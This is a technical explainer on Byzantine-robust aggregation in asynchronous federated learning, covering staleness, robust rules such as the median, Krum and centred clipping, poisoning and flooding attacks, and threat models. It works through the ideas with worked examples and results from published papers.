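# Robust aggregation in asynchronous federated learning with Byzantine clients

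## What asynchronous federated learning and robust aggregation are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device, or client, trains on its own data and sends an update to a server, which keeps the shared model and combines the updates. An update is either a gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest) or the change to the model after several steps of local training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, whose data can be too private or too large to copy to a data centre.

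Since the server never sees the data, it cannot check whether an update came from honest training, and one bad client can spoil the model. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of the updates with a rule that tolerates a minority of bad ones. The standard rules compare many updates that clients computed on the same model. An asynchronous server has no such set to compare, because updates arrive one at a time and were computed on different models, some of them outdated.

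### Synchronous rounds and the straggler problem

McMahan and colleagues organised training in rounds. In a synchronous round the server sends the current model version, $w_t$, to $n$ clients, waits until all of them have replied, and then makes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(w_t)$$

Here $g_i(w_t)$ is the update that client $i$ computed on $w_t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Every update in the sum is computed on the same model version.

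A round lasts until its slowest client finishes. Devices differ in processor, battery and connection, and a client that takes much longer than the rest (a straggler) keeps the others idle. One remedy is over-selection, in which the server invites about 30% more clients than it needs and keeps the fastest replies. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues argue in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) that this wastes the slower clients' work and biases the selection of clients. Larger rounds also helped little in their simulations, where going from 100 to 1,000 clients per round cut the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy by less than half.

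### Updating the model on every arrival

A fully asynchronous server does not wait. Whenever an update arrives from some client $i$, it makes a step at once:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_i(w_{t-\tau})$$

The server then sends $w_{t+1}$ back to that client, which starts training again. Client $i$ computed its update on $w_{t-\tau}$, the newest version when it started. The server has made $\tau$ steps since then, and $\tau$ is the staleness of the update. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this form in *SecureAFL*. Some papers count one higher. In *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a fresh update has a delay of 1.

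Suppose client A needs 2 minutes per update, client B needs 5 and client C needs 9. All three start from $w_0$ at minute 0.

| Server step | Minute | Client | Trained on | Applied to | Staleness τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | $w_0$ | $w_0$ | 0 | $w_1$ |
| 2 | 4 | A | $w_1$ | $w_1$ | 0 | $w_2$ |
| 3 | 5 | B | $w_0$ | $w_2$ | 2 | $w_3$ |
| 4 | 6 | A | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | 1 | $w_4$ |
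| 5 | 8 | A | $w_4$ | $w_4$ | 0 | $w_5$ |
| 6 | 9 | C | $w_0$ | $w_5$ | 5 | $w_6$ |

A synchronous server would have made one step in those nine minutes. The asynchronous server made six, but C's update was computed from a model that was long out of date when the update arrived, even though C followed the protocol. An update's staleness depends on the other clients' speed as well as the sender's. If A took one minute per update instead of two, C would still need nine, but its update would be staler on arrival. A also sent four of the six updates despite being one of three clients, so a client's share of the updates can be far larger than its share of the clients.

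### FedAsync and FedBuff

FedAsync, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) proposed in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, is the basic fully asynchronous design. A client trains for several steps, with a penalty for straying far from the model it received, and sends back its whole local model $w_{new}$. The server mixes that model into its own with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which it may lower for stale arrivals: $w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)w_t + \alpha w_{new}$. The same step can be written as

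$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,(w_{t-\tau} - w_{new}) - \alpha\,(w_t - w_{t-\tau})$$

The first bracket is the client's own update. The second is the progress the server made while the client was training, and the step undoes a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The second bracket is zero for a fresh client. Xie and colleagues tested FedAsync on 100 simulated devices, drawing each update's staleness at random up to a maximum of 4 or 16 steps. For the same number of gradients, FedAsync learned faster than synchronous averaging when staleness was low, and about as fast in the worst case. Because staleness was random, the test provides little evidence about what happens when the same few clients are always late.

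FedBuff, designed by Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, is semi-asynchronous. Clients start and finish at their own pace, but the server stores their updates in a buffer and changes the model only when the buffer holds $K$ of them, by subtracting their average times the step size. With $K=1$ this is ordinary asynchronous training, as *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out. A larger buffer means fewer server steps and so less staleness. If the maximum staleness is $\tau_{\max}$ without a buffer, it is at most $\lceil \tau_{\max}/K \rceil$ with one. With the three clients above and $K=2$, the server steps at minutes 4, 6 and 9, and C's update arrives with staleness 2 instead of 5. Both updates in the first buffer come from A.

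Nguyen and colleagues counted client trips, where one trip is a download, a pass over the local data and an upload. With 1,000 clients training at a time, FedBuff with $K=10$ needed 31,900 trips to reach 90% accuracy on CelebA, a set of face photographs, while FedAsync needed 37,100 and the best synchronous method 104,000. On Sent140, a set of tweets, FedBuff needed 124,700, FedAsync 308,900 and the best synchronous method 216,000, so updating on every arrival can take more trips than waiting. A buffer of 100 was worse than one of 10 on all three datasets tested. Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to support secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of several updates and so needs at least two. This hides the individual updates from any rule that has to compare them. Their convergence proof assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed size. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning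 with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Toghani and Uribe, 2022) later removed that assumption.

### Byzantine clients and poisoning

The word "Byzantine" comes from the theory of distributed computing. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes Byzantine faults from milder ones, in which a component crashes and loses its state, fails to answer, or answers too early or too late. A Byzantine component may do anything, whether from malice or a temporary malfunction, so a Byzantine client may send the server any update. An honest client follows the protocol, though it can still be slow or have unusual data.

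Proofs usually assume powerful Byzantine clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that they know the server's rule and every honest update, and that they can act together. Even one such client can set the average to any value. If four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7, their average is 1.15 and their sum is 4.6. A fifth client that wants the server to compute −5 sends $5 \times (-5) - 4.6 = -29.6$. The same algebra works for vectors of any length and for any weighted sum in which the Byzantine client has a non-zero weight, so fixed weights don't prevent the attack.

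In a poisoning attack, the attacker can corrupt the data on the clients it controls, or leave the data alone and alter the updates. Gao and colleagues classify these attacks by aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, for instance by training on wrong labels, reversing the sign of the update or sending random noise. After a backdoor attack, the model works normally except on inputs chosen by the attacker, such as images with a small added pattern. Backdoors are harder to notice because they barely change overall accuracy.

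### The standard robust rules

The coordinate-wise median returns the middle value of each entry across the update vectors. If a Byzantine client sends 100, then together with the four numbers from the honest clients the sorted values are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.7 and 100. Their median is 1.1, while their average is 20.92. If the Byzantine client sends −100 instead, the median is 1.0. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1.

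The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. The server discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest, as defined in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). Cutting one value from each end of the numbers above gives a trimmed mean of 1.27. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) found that the trimmed mean reaches the best possible order of statistical error, while the median comes close under weaker assumptions about the data.

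Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the updates. With $b$ Byzantine clients among $n$, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-b-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score. The proof requires $2b+2<n$. In the example, each number is scored on its two nearest neighbours, and Krum picks 1.0. The score uses only near neighbours because otherwise some Byzantine clients could send distant vectors to shift the centre of the whole set, and another could send an update at that centre and be selected. MultiKrum, a common variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates.

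The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances (not squared distances) to all the updates. It is the ordinary median for single numbers. No closed-form formula exists for vectors, and *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with an iterative method, the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm.

Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result. The server shortens each update's difference from $v$ to a length of at most $r$ and adds the average of the shortened differences to $v$:

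$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert g_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With $v=1.0$ and $r=0.5$, the five numbers give 1.18. The Byzantine 100 contributes 0.1, the most any client can. Given $v$ and $r$, the server can compute each client's term without using the other updates, which it can't do with the median or Krum.

### The guarantee

What should a robust rule promise? The usual answer is closeness to the average of the honest updates, which the server cannot compute because it does not know who is honest. In the form that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) use in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most a constant times the Byzantine share of clients times the squared honest spread:

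$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,\rho^2, \qquad \delta = \frac{b}{n}$$

On the left, $\hat g$ is the rule's output and $\bar g$ is the average over honest clients. The expectation is over the sampling noise in the updates and any randomness in the rule.

The share $\delta$ must stay below a breakdown point $\delta_{\max}$, which differs from rule to rule and is always under one half. Beyond one half, the bad clients are the majority, and there is no way to determine which group to follow. Below $\delta_{\max}$, the permitted error shrinks as $\delta$ decreases.

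The honest spread $\rho$ measures how far apart honest updates lie. For any two honest clients, the expected squared distance between their updates is at most $\rho^2$. If all honest clients send the same vector, the spread is zero and the aggregation rule must return that vector. The more honest updates differ, the harder it is to distinguish a Byzantine update from them. The spread includes variation from both random sampling and differences in local data, and treats them the same way.

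The constant $c$ measures the quality of the rule, and proven values can be very loose. Karimireddy and colleagues proved the bound for centred clipping with $\delta_{\max}=0.1$ and $c=4000$, and noted that they had not tried to tighten these values. At a Byzantine share of one tenth, this allows an error of up to 20 times the spread. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the error scales, but not for predicting its size. No rule can improve on this scaling, since Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that for some sets of updates every rule has an error of order $\delta\rho^2$. Adding clients does not remove this error if the Byzantine share stays the same.

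The older rules do not meet the definition without modification. With no Byzantine clients the right-hand side is zero, so the rule has to return the exact average, but the median of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7 is 1.05 and their average is 1.15. In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues fix this by shuffling the updates, averaging them in small groups and applying the rule to the group averages. With that step added, they proved the bound for Krum and the geometric median, and for the coordinate-wise median with an extra factor that grows with the length of the vectors. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle can put every Byzantine update in a different group, and groups of $s$ then raise the Byzantine share by a factor of $s$.

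A stricter version requires the bound to hold for every possible set of inputs, not just in expectation. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's coefficient as the largest possible ratio between its squared error and the honest updates' mean squared distance from their own average. No rule can have a coefficient below $b/(n-2b)$, which is 0.33 for $n=20$ clients of which $b=4$ are Byzantine. For the same setting, the paper bounds Krum's coefficient between 1.29 and 7.77, and MultiKrum's between 1.33 and 4.43 when it averages the 16 best-scoring updates. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not yet show which rule is better in the worst case, although practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum.

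In synchronous training, the guarantee extends from one aggregation step to the whole run. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the aggregation rule satisfies the guarantee and clients average their gradients over time, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss falls to order $c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds how much the gradients differ because of the clients' data. If the data differ, training can stall at that level, and in general no algorithm can do better than order $\delta\zeta^2$. These results don't rule out backdoors, because an update can lie well within the spread of honest updates and still implant a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues leave that problem open.

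## Why aggregation rules built for synchronous rounds fail on late updates

The standard robust rules depend on receiving a batch of updates, all computed from the same model version, with one update from each client. A synchronous round provides all three conditions, and fully asynchronous training removes them. If the server rejects late updates as a defense, it may also lose data that only slow clients hold.

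### A batch of one

When there is only one update to aggregate, the median and geometric median both return it unchanged. The trimmed mean either cuts nothing and returns the update, or cuts it and has nothing left to average. Krum's score uses $n-b-2$ neighbours, which is negative for $n=1$ even with $b=0$, so the score is undefined. A client whose update arrives alone therefore controls the whole step. Gao and colleagues list 17 defences for synchronous training, from the median to recent backdoor detectors, and classify all of them as requiring a batch of updates without delay.

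In centred clipping, the server can compute each client's term separately, but it needs a starting guess $v$, which in a synchronous round comes from many clients' earlier updates. Otsuka and colleagues state more generally that a rule that transforms each update on its own and averages the results cannot be robust unless it also has some outside information.

Suppose the server applies a function $f$ to every update and averages the outputs. If all clients are honest and send the same vector $g$, the rule must return $g$ to meet the guarantee, so $f(g)=g$. Since $g$ could be any vector, $f$ leaves every update unchanged. The rule is then the plain average, which a single Byzantine client can set to any value.

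A server that handles updates one at a time has no batch to compare each update against. It can instead wait for more updates, store earlier ones for comparison, or compute a reference from its own data.

### How staleness widens the honest spread

Even if the server collects several updates, the honest ones differ because clients computed them on different model versions, as well as because of sampling noise and differences in data.

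Two assumptions are enough to bound this extra difference. The first is smoothness with constant $L$: if the model moves by a distance $d$, a client's gradient changes by at most $Ld$. The second is that every update the server applies has length at most $G$. One server step then moves the model by at most $\eta G$, and $\tau$ steps move it by at most $\eta\tau G$. It follows that

$$\lVert g_i(w_t) - g_i(w_{t-\tau})\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-\tau}\rVert \;\le\; L\,\eta\,\tau\,G$$

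The left side measures the difference between the gradient client $i$ sent and the one it would have sent from the current model, for the same data sample. The bound is proportional to both the staleness and the step size $\eta$. Halving $\eta$ halves the bound but slows training.

Analyses such as that of Otsuka and colleagues assume that honest gradients have length at most $G$, but a Byzantine client can send a much longer one. If the server applies it in full, the model changes so much that honest clients already training return gradients computed far from the current parameters. An attacker can therefore increase the spread among honest updates as well as hide its own updates within that spread. The server can prevent this by shortening any update longer than $G$ to length $G$ before applying it.

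Now take two honest clients with staleness $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$. Let $\rho$ be the honest spread they would have on a common model. Their starting models are at most $\eta\,|\tau_i-\tau_j|\,G$ apart, so by the triangle inequality

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i(w_{t-\tau_i}) - g_j(w_{t-\tau_j})\rVert^2} \;\le\; \rho + L\,\eta\,|\tau_i-\tau_j|\,G$$

Write $\Delta$ for the largest difference in staleness between two honest updates in the batch. The guarantee for a robust rule becomes

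$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,(\rho + L\,\eta\,\Delta\,G)^2$$

where $\delta$ is now the Byzantine share of the batch. The rule and its constant $c$ are the same as before. What has changed is the spread, and it enters squared, so once staleness is the main source of disagreement, doubling $\Delta$ roughly quadruples the permitted squared error. If all honest updates are equally late, $\Delta$ is zero and the rule approximates their average as well as it would in a synchronous round. (That average is still out of date, which is a separate problem.)

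Kang and Li (2024) examined this spread in *AsyncFilter* by training a small classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 500 simulated clients, most of them fast and a few very slow. The server aggregated whenever 150 updates had arrived. They plotted the updates with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane so that near neighbours stay near. Updates with the same staleness clustered around a common centre, and differences in the clients' data scattered them around that centre. Kang and Li report that even with identical data, updates from different model versions differed more from each other than poisoned updates did from genuine ones.

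This supports the derivation only qualitatively, because Kang and Li give no distances for the comparison and t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups. Their formulas also treat a client's whole local model as its update. These models differ partly because they started from different versions of the global model, so the effect would probably be smaller for gradients.

### What the attacker gains

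A model with one parameter $w$ is enough to show the damage. Its loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, so its gradient at $w$ is $w$. Suppose $w$ has been shrinking by 10% per step and is now 1. Five steps ago it was $1/0.9^5 \approx 1.69$, and ten steps ago it was $1/0.9^{10} \approx 2.87$. Three honest clients with staleness 0, 5 and 10 therefore send 1.0, 1.69 and 2.87, even with identical data and no sampling noise. Two attackers both send 2.87. In a comparable synchronous round, three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 because of noise, and the two attackers both send 1.1.

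| Case | Honest updates | Attackers' updates | Median of all five | Correct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Late updates | 1.0, 1.69, 2.87 | 2.87, 2.87 | 2.87 | 1.0 |

In both cases the attackers are a minority and the median stays within the range of the honest updates, as it should. But in the second case that range is more than nine times as wide, and the error grows from 0.1 to 1.87. No test on these five numbers could identify the attackers, because each attacker sends the same value that an honest client sent.

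The drift bound is loose here but has the right order of magnitude. With $L=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $G=2.87$ (the largest gradient in the last ten steps), the bound at staleness 10 is 2.87, while the actual drift is 1.87.

Published attacks already scale malicious updates to the spread of honest ones. In the Min-Max attack, as Kang and Li describe it, the attacker keeps its update no farther from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under that limit, it can send any value from 0.9 to 1.1 in the synchronous case and from 1.0 to 2.87 in the asynchronous case. Staleness therefore widens the attacker's range without any change to its method.

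Kang and Li tested FLDetector, a defence built for synchronous rounds, in semi-asynchronous training. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past ones and rejects clients whose updates don't match the prediction. The 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, had non-identical data, and the server aggregated 40 updates at a time. The attacks were Min-Max, Min-Sum (Min-Max with summed squared distances), LIE (a small shift in every entry of the honest average) and GD (updates that push the model against the honest direction). Each cell below gives the final accuracy in percent, first for FedBuff without a defence and then with FLDetector. All four datasets contain small images in ten classes.

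| Dataset | No attack | GD | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0 / 95.1 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 96.9 / 93.6 | 89.0 / 84.9 | 97.4 / 95.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 86.5 / 82.5 | 72.2 / 69.1 | 86.2 / 82.2 | 77.4 / 71.1 | 65.9 / 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 / 81.2 | 70.3 / 75.3 | 52.0 / 48.5 | 84.7 / 79.4 | 85.2 / 85.6 |
| CINIC-10 | 56.0 / 53.4 | 10.0 / 46.3 | 26.3 / 10.3 | 17.3 / 42.0 | 51.3 / 50.5 |

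In 11 of the 16 attacked cases, the model did worse with FLDetector than with no defence. Without an attack, the detector lowered the model's score by 1.9 to 4.0 points, which suggests it was rejecting useful honest updates. It still helped a great deal in a few cases, most of all against GD on CINIC-10. Differences of about a point probably mean little, since the undefended model on CIFAR-10 scored higher under two attacks than without an attack.

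Kang and Li attribute the losses on MNIST to the detector not accounting for staleness. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause because they report no synchronous run of FLDetector with the same clients and data. Non-identical data across clients could cause some of the same mistakes.

### The honest average is out of date too

In the example, a perfect rule that averaged only the honest updates would return 1.85, while the correct gradient is 1.0. Late honest clients therefore cause 0.85 of the total error of 1.87, and the attackers cause the other 1.02. A better aggregation rule can reduce the attackers' part but not the late clients' part, because every robust rule is designed to estimate the honest average, which is wrong here.

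In this example the stale gradients have the right sign, so the server only takes too long a step, but stale gradients can also have the wrong sign. Suppose noise has carried $w$ past the minimum at zero, from 0.5 ten steps ago through 0.2 five steps ago to −0.1 now. The honest gradients are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which average 0.2. The server subtracts a positive number from a negative $w$ and moves away from the minimum, even though there is no attacker.

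How much late updates help an attacker depends on $\Delta$, the difference in staleness between honest updates, and on the Byzantine share. Late updates also shift the honest average by an amount that depends on the staleness itself, even when every client is honest. If all clients are ten steps late, only this shift remains.

The same split appears in the analysis by Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*. Their method aggregates the latest update of every client, and their Lemma 4.1 bounds the distance between the aggregate $\hat g_t$ and the true gradient $\nabla f$ at the current model:

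$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_t - \nabla f\rVert^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+c_\lambda n)\,\tilde\sigma^2}{t} + \frac{(1+c_\lambda)\,(\tau_{\max} D L)^2}{t^2}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\sigma^2$ measures noise, $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest current delay and $D$ is the diameter of the set of permitted models. The constant $c_\lambda$ replaces $c\,\delta$ in the guarantee and, with the best rules, falls to zero when no updates are Byzantine.

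The second fraction is the bias from staleness. Its $c_\lambda$ part comes from the extra spread between honest clients, and the 1 comes from the shift of their average, so the 1 remains even when $c_\lambda=0$. In the proof, ignoring noise, the honest average lies within $4\tau_{\max}DL/t$ of the true gradient, and each honest client lies within $8\tau_{\max}DL/t$ of that average.

The training method shrinks the bias, which an aggregation rule can't do, by having clients evaluate their gradients at a running average of past models. This average moves less with every step, so the bias falls as $t$ grows. If the largest delay is 20, the shift of the honest average is at most $0.8\,DL$ at step 100 and $0.008\,DL$ at step 10,000. The main delay term in the final error after $T$ steps therefore falls as $1/T$, while the noise term falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Dahan and Levy conclude that the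 bias does not worsen the overall rate. They prove this for convex losses and identical data, with fewer than half of the updates coming from Byzantine clients.

### Clients no longer have equal votes

A synchronous server receives one update from each client in each round, so the Byzantine share of updates equals the Byzantine share of clients. Dahan and Levy point out that the two shares can differ in asynchronous training because fast clients take part in more steps, and that the share of updates then matters more.

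In the earlier timetable, the six updates came from clients A, A, B, A, A and C, in that order. Suppose the server takes the median of every three updates as they arrive. Each batch contains two updates from A, so if A is Byzantine, it decides both medians, even though it is only one of three clients and the median can withstand any Byzantine minority among its inputs.

A larger simulation by Otsuka and colleagues had 25 clients of unequal speed, five of them Byzantine. The five sent a third of the updates at their ordinary speed, and up to 94% when they deliberately reported more often (flooding).

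The server could give clients equal weight again by keeping only the latest update from each, but those updates may not be equally accurate. In Dahan and Levy's method, a client sends an estimate that improves with each report, and after $s$ reports its expected squared error is at most $\tilde\sigma^2/s$. If two honest clients have independent errors equal to this bound, one after 4 reports and the other after 400, their plain average has an expected squared error of about $0.063\,\tilde\sigma^2$. Weighting them by their number of reports reduces the error to about $0.0025\,\tilde\sigma^2$, which is about 25 times smaller. Equal weights therefore make the result less accurate than necessary when every client is honest, but weighting by reports gives the most influence to whichever client reports most, honest or not.

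### Slow clients may hold unusual data

Rejecting late updates can do harm if a client's speed is related to its data. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2024) say in *FedStaleWeight* that slow clients often hold differently distributed data. They don't measure how often, but one possible reason is that people with old phones may differ from people with new ones in income, region or language.

The experiments test an extreme case with ten fast clients, which take 1 to 2 units of time per update, and five slow clients, which take 8 to 12. The datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, each have ten classes. Only the slow clients hold examples of classes 0 to 3, and the fast clients share the other six classes. The server waits for five updates before each step.

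From these figures, the slow clients make up a third of all clients and hold four tenths of the classes, but they send only about 7% of the updates. By Ma and colleagues' formula, expected staleness is about 14 steps for a slow client and about 2 for a fast one. If the server rejected every update more than 8 steps late, it would keep almost all updates from the fast clients and few or none from the slow ones. The model would then be trained on hardly any examples of classes 0 to 3, so its accuracy on a balanced test set could be little more than 60%, however well it learned the other classes.

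A filter based on distance has the same problem even if it ignores staleness. Slow clients' updates lie far from the others because those clients started from an old model and because their data differ. The two effects can add up, so the most valuable honest updates may look the most suspicious. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, giving late updates more weight led to higher accuracy than treating all updates alike, whereas a cautious defence would give them less weight. The experiments included no attackers, though, and an attacker who knew of such a scheme could delay its updates to gain weight.

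Kang and Li group updates by staleness before comparing them. This removes the effect of starting from an older model, but not the effect of differences in clients' data. If only slow clients hold certain classes, the late groups would consist mostly of clients with unusual data. Comparisons within each group would be fairer, but would rest on very few updates.

### Don't convergence results already allow any delay?

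The drift bound $L\eta\tau G$ may look far too pessimistic, because asynchronous SGD (stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a gradient from a random sample of data) is known to work well with very late updates. Older analyses gave convergence rates that worsened with the largest delay. In 2022, Mishchenko and colleagues, and separately Koloskova and colleagues, proved rates that do not depend on the largest delay, which suggests that one extremely slow client may not harm convergence.

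Otsuka and colleagues, among them Koloskova herself, give a rate of this kind for training without Byzantine clients. After $T$ steps the expected squared gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\sigma^2F}{T}} + \left(\frac{LF}{T}\right)^{2/3}\big((n-1)^2G^2\big)^{1/3} + \frac{LF}{T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise and $F$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. The number of clients appears in the formula, but no delay does.

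The proof compares the model's real path with an idealised one, the virtual iterate. The server subtracts each gradient when it arrives, whereas the idealised path includes that subtraction as soon as the client receives the model and starts computing. At any moment, the two paths therefore differ by the gradients that clients are still computing.

When an update has just arrived and its sender has not yet started again, each of the other $n-1$ clients has one gradient under way, so the paths differ by at most $n-1$ gradients, or a distance of $(n-1)\eta G$. Each client accounts for only one of these gradients, however long it takes. Smoothness then limits the resulting error in the gradient to $L\eta(n-1)G$, which is the drift bound with $n-1$ in place of $\tau$. The rest of the proof can follow the usual analysis of synchronous SGD.

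In the timetable with clients A, B and C, each server step makes the gradients that the other two clients are computing one step older, which adds up to 12 steps of ageing over six server steps. The six applied updates had a total staleness of 8, and the two gradients still under way after the last step account for the other 4. With $n$ clients, each server step adds $n-1$ steps of ageing, so average staleness cannot exceed $n-1$, and one very late update means that many others were nearly fresh.

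This argument is sound for the sum of all gradients over time, in which a late gradient is only a postponed one. It doesn't carry over to a robust rule, which compares individual updates at one moment. In the median example, two of the three honest updates are far from the current gradient when the rule compares them, and near agreement between the sums later doesn't help.

Byzantine clients also break the argument, because the idealised path contains every gradient that clients send, including the Byzantine ones. If most updates are Byzantine, most of the path consists of arbitrary vectors, and proving that the real model stays near it is useless. Otsuka and colleagues make this point, and note that the attacker can make the Byzantine proportion as large as they like. The distance bound also fails if the server doesn't limit the length of updates, because a single missing gradient can then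 be arbitrarily long.

The limit on average staleness does not protect the honest clients either. Suppose A is Byzantine and reports once per second, while B still needs five minutes and C nine. The average staleness over all updates stays at about 2, consistent with the argument, because nearly all of them come from A and are fresh. But B's updates are now about 300 steps late and C's about 540.

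The real and idealised paths stay close because every gradient on the idealised path eventually reaches the real one. If the server's filter rejects an honest gradient, that gradient never reaches the real path, and the gap grows with each rejection. Leaving rejected gradients out of both paths avoids this gap, but the idealised path then follows only the clients that pass the filter. If these are mostly fast clients, the proof describes convergence on the fast clients' data.

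Researchers have got round the problem by adding an assumption or a weighting rule that limits the Byzantine part of the path. Dahan and Levy assume that Byzantine clients send less than half of the updates at every point in training. Otsuka and colleagues drop that assumption, but their method, Throttle, has to reduce the weight of repeated updates from the same client. They compare the real path with an idealised one that contains no Byzantine updates. The two stay close only because each client's total weight is limited, and the attackers still cause an error that does not go away with more training.

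## Stating what the attacker controls: clients, updates and timing

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what it knows. A proof or test of a defence applies only to attackers that fit it. In synchronous training, the main assumption concerns the share of clients that are Byzantine, usually less than one half. An asynchronous threat model must also specify how often and when Byzantine clients send updates, and how many identities they can use.

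### Counting clients or counting updates

Because fast clients have more influence on an asynchronous server, Dahan and Levy limit the Byzantine share of updates rather than of clients. They assume that after any number of steps $t$, the server has received at most $\lambda t$ Byzantine updates, where $\lambda$ is below one half.

Dahan and Levy's limit applies to the whole history of updates, so it allows long bursts of Byzantine ones. If $\lambda=0.4$ and 100 of the first 1,000 updates were Byzantine, the next 500 can all be Byzantine without breaking the assumption, since 600 is 40% of 1,500. Their method can tolerate such a burst because it weights each client by its total number of updates so far. During the same burst, a server that emptied its buffer after every ten updates would fill 50 buffers in a row with only Byzantine updates.

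Kardam, the first asynchronous defence (2018), needs a stricter condition. According to *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), at least $b+1$ of any $2b+1$ successive updates must be honest. With five Byzantine clients, at least six of any eleven successive updates must be honest, so six Byzantine updates in a row break the condition. Xie and colleagues consider it very hard to satisfy in practice. They also call a limit on the number of Byzantine clients meaningless in fully asynchronous training, because a single client could have sent all the recent updates.

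The share of clients an attacker controls still matters when the server limits each client's weight, for example by giving each client one vote however often it reports. A threat model should measure the attacker's share in the unit the server weights, whether that is clients or updates. If it counts clients while the server counts updates, it can greatly understate the attacker's influence.

### Flooding

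Otsuka and colleagues also object to threat models that limit the attacker's share of updates. An attacker decides how often its clients report, so these models assume that it will choose not to flood the server. In their view, this assumption avoids the main difficulty of asynchronous training.

In their simulation of 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, each client reports at random times at a fixed average rate (a Poisson process). If the honest clients together send one update per unit of time, the Byzantine clients together send $\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which they have raised their normal rate. The Byzantine share of updates is therefore

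$$\frac{\rho/2}{1+\rho/2} = \frac{\rho}{2+\rho}$$

The share rises from 1/3 at $\rho=1$ to 0.94 at $\rho=30$. It reaches one half at $\rho=2$, so these five clients need only double their rate. (The paper's main text gives 25 clients and its appendix 20, but the formula depends only on the total rates of the two groups.)

Flooding can also take little computation. An honest client has to train before each report, but the flooding clients in these simulations send a fixed or random vector without computing a gradient. Only their connection and any rules the server imposes limit how often they can report.

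Flooding also makes honest updates staler. The server receives 1.5 updates for every honest one at $\rho=1$ and 16 at $\rho=30$, so an honest client that is 10 steps late at $\rho=1$ would be about 107 steps late at $\rho=30$. This matters for proofs that assume a maximum delay. The error bound that Gao and colleagues prove for SecureAFL has a term proportional to $\tau_{\max}^2$, which would grow about 114 times if the maximum delay also rose by a factor of about 10.7.

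Dahan and Levy's assumption can still be reasonable if the server enforces it. Suppose 20 honest clients each send one update per minute on average, and at most five clients are Byzantine. If the server accepts fewer than four updates per minute from any client, it will accept fewer than 20 per minute from the five Byzantine clients, so their updates remain a minority. This requires an upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients, reliable identities, and honest clients that keep reporting. The rate limit also wastes some work by any honest client that is more than four times as fast as the average.

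### How often attackers fill most of a buffer

Collecting several updates before each step does not ensure an honest majority, even when most updates are honest. Let $p$ be the Byzantine share of updates, and suppose that each arrival is Byzantine with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that at least six updates in a buffer of ten are Byzantine is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

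| Client speeds | Byzantine share of updates | Six or more of ten | Five or more of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 clients equally fast | 0.20 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Otsuka and colleagues' model, ρ = 1 | 0.33 | 7.7% | 21.3% |
| ρ = 3 | 0.60 | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| ρ = 10 | 0.83 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| ρ = 30 | 0.94 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

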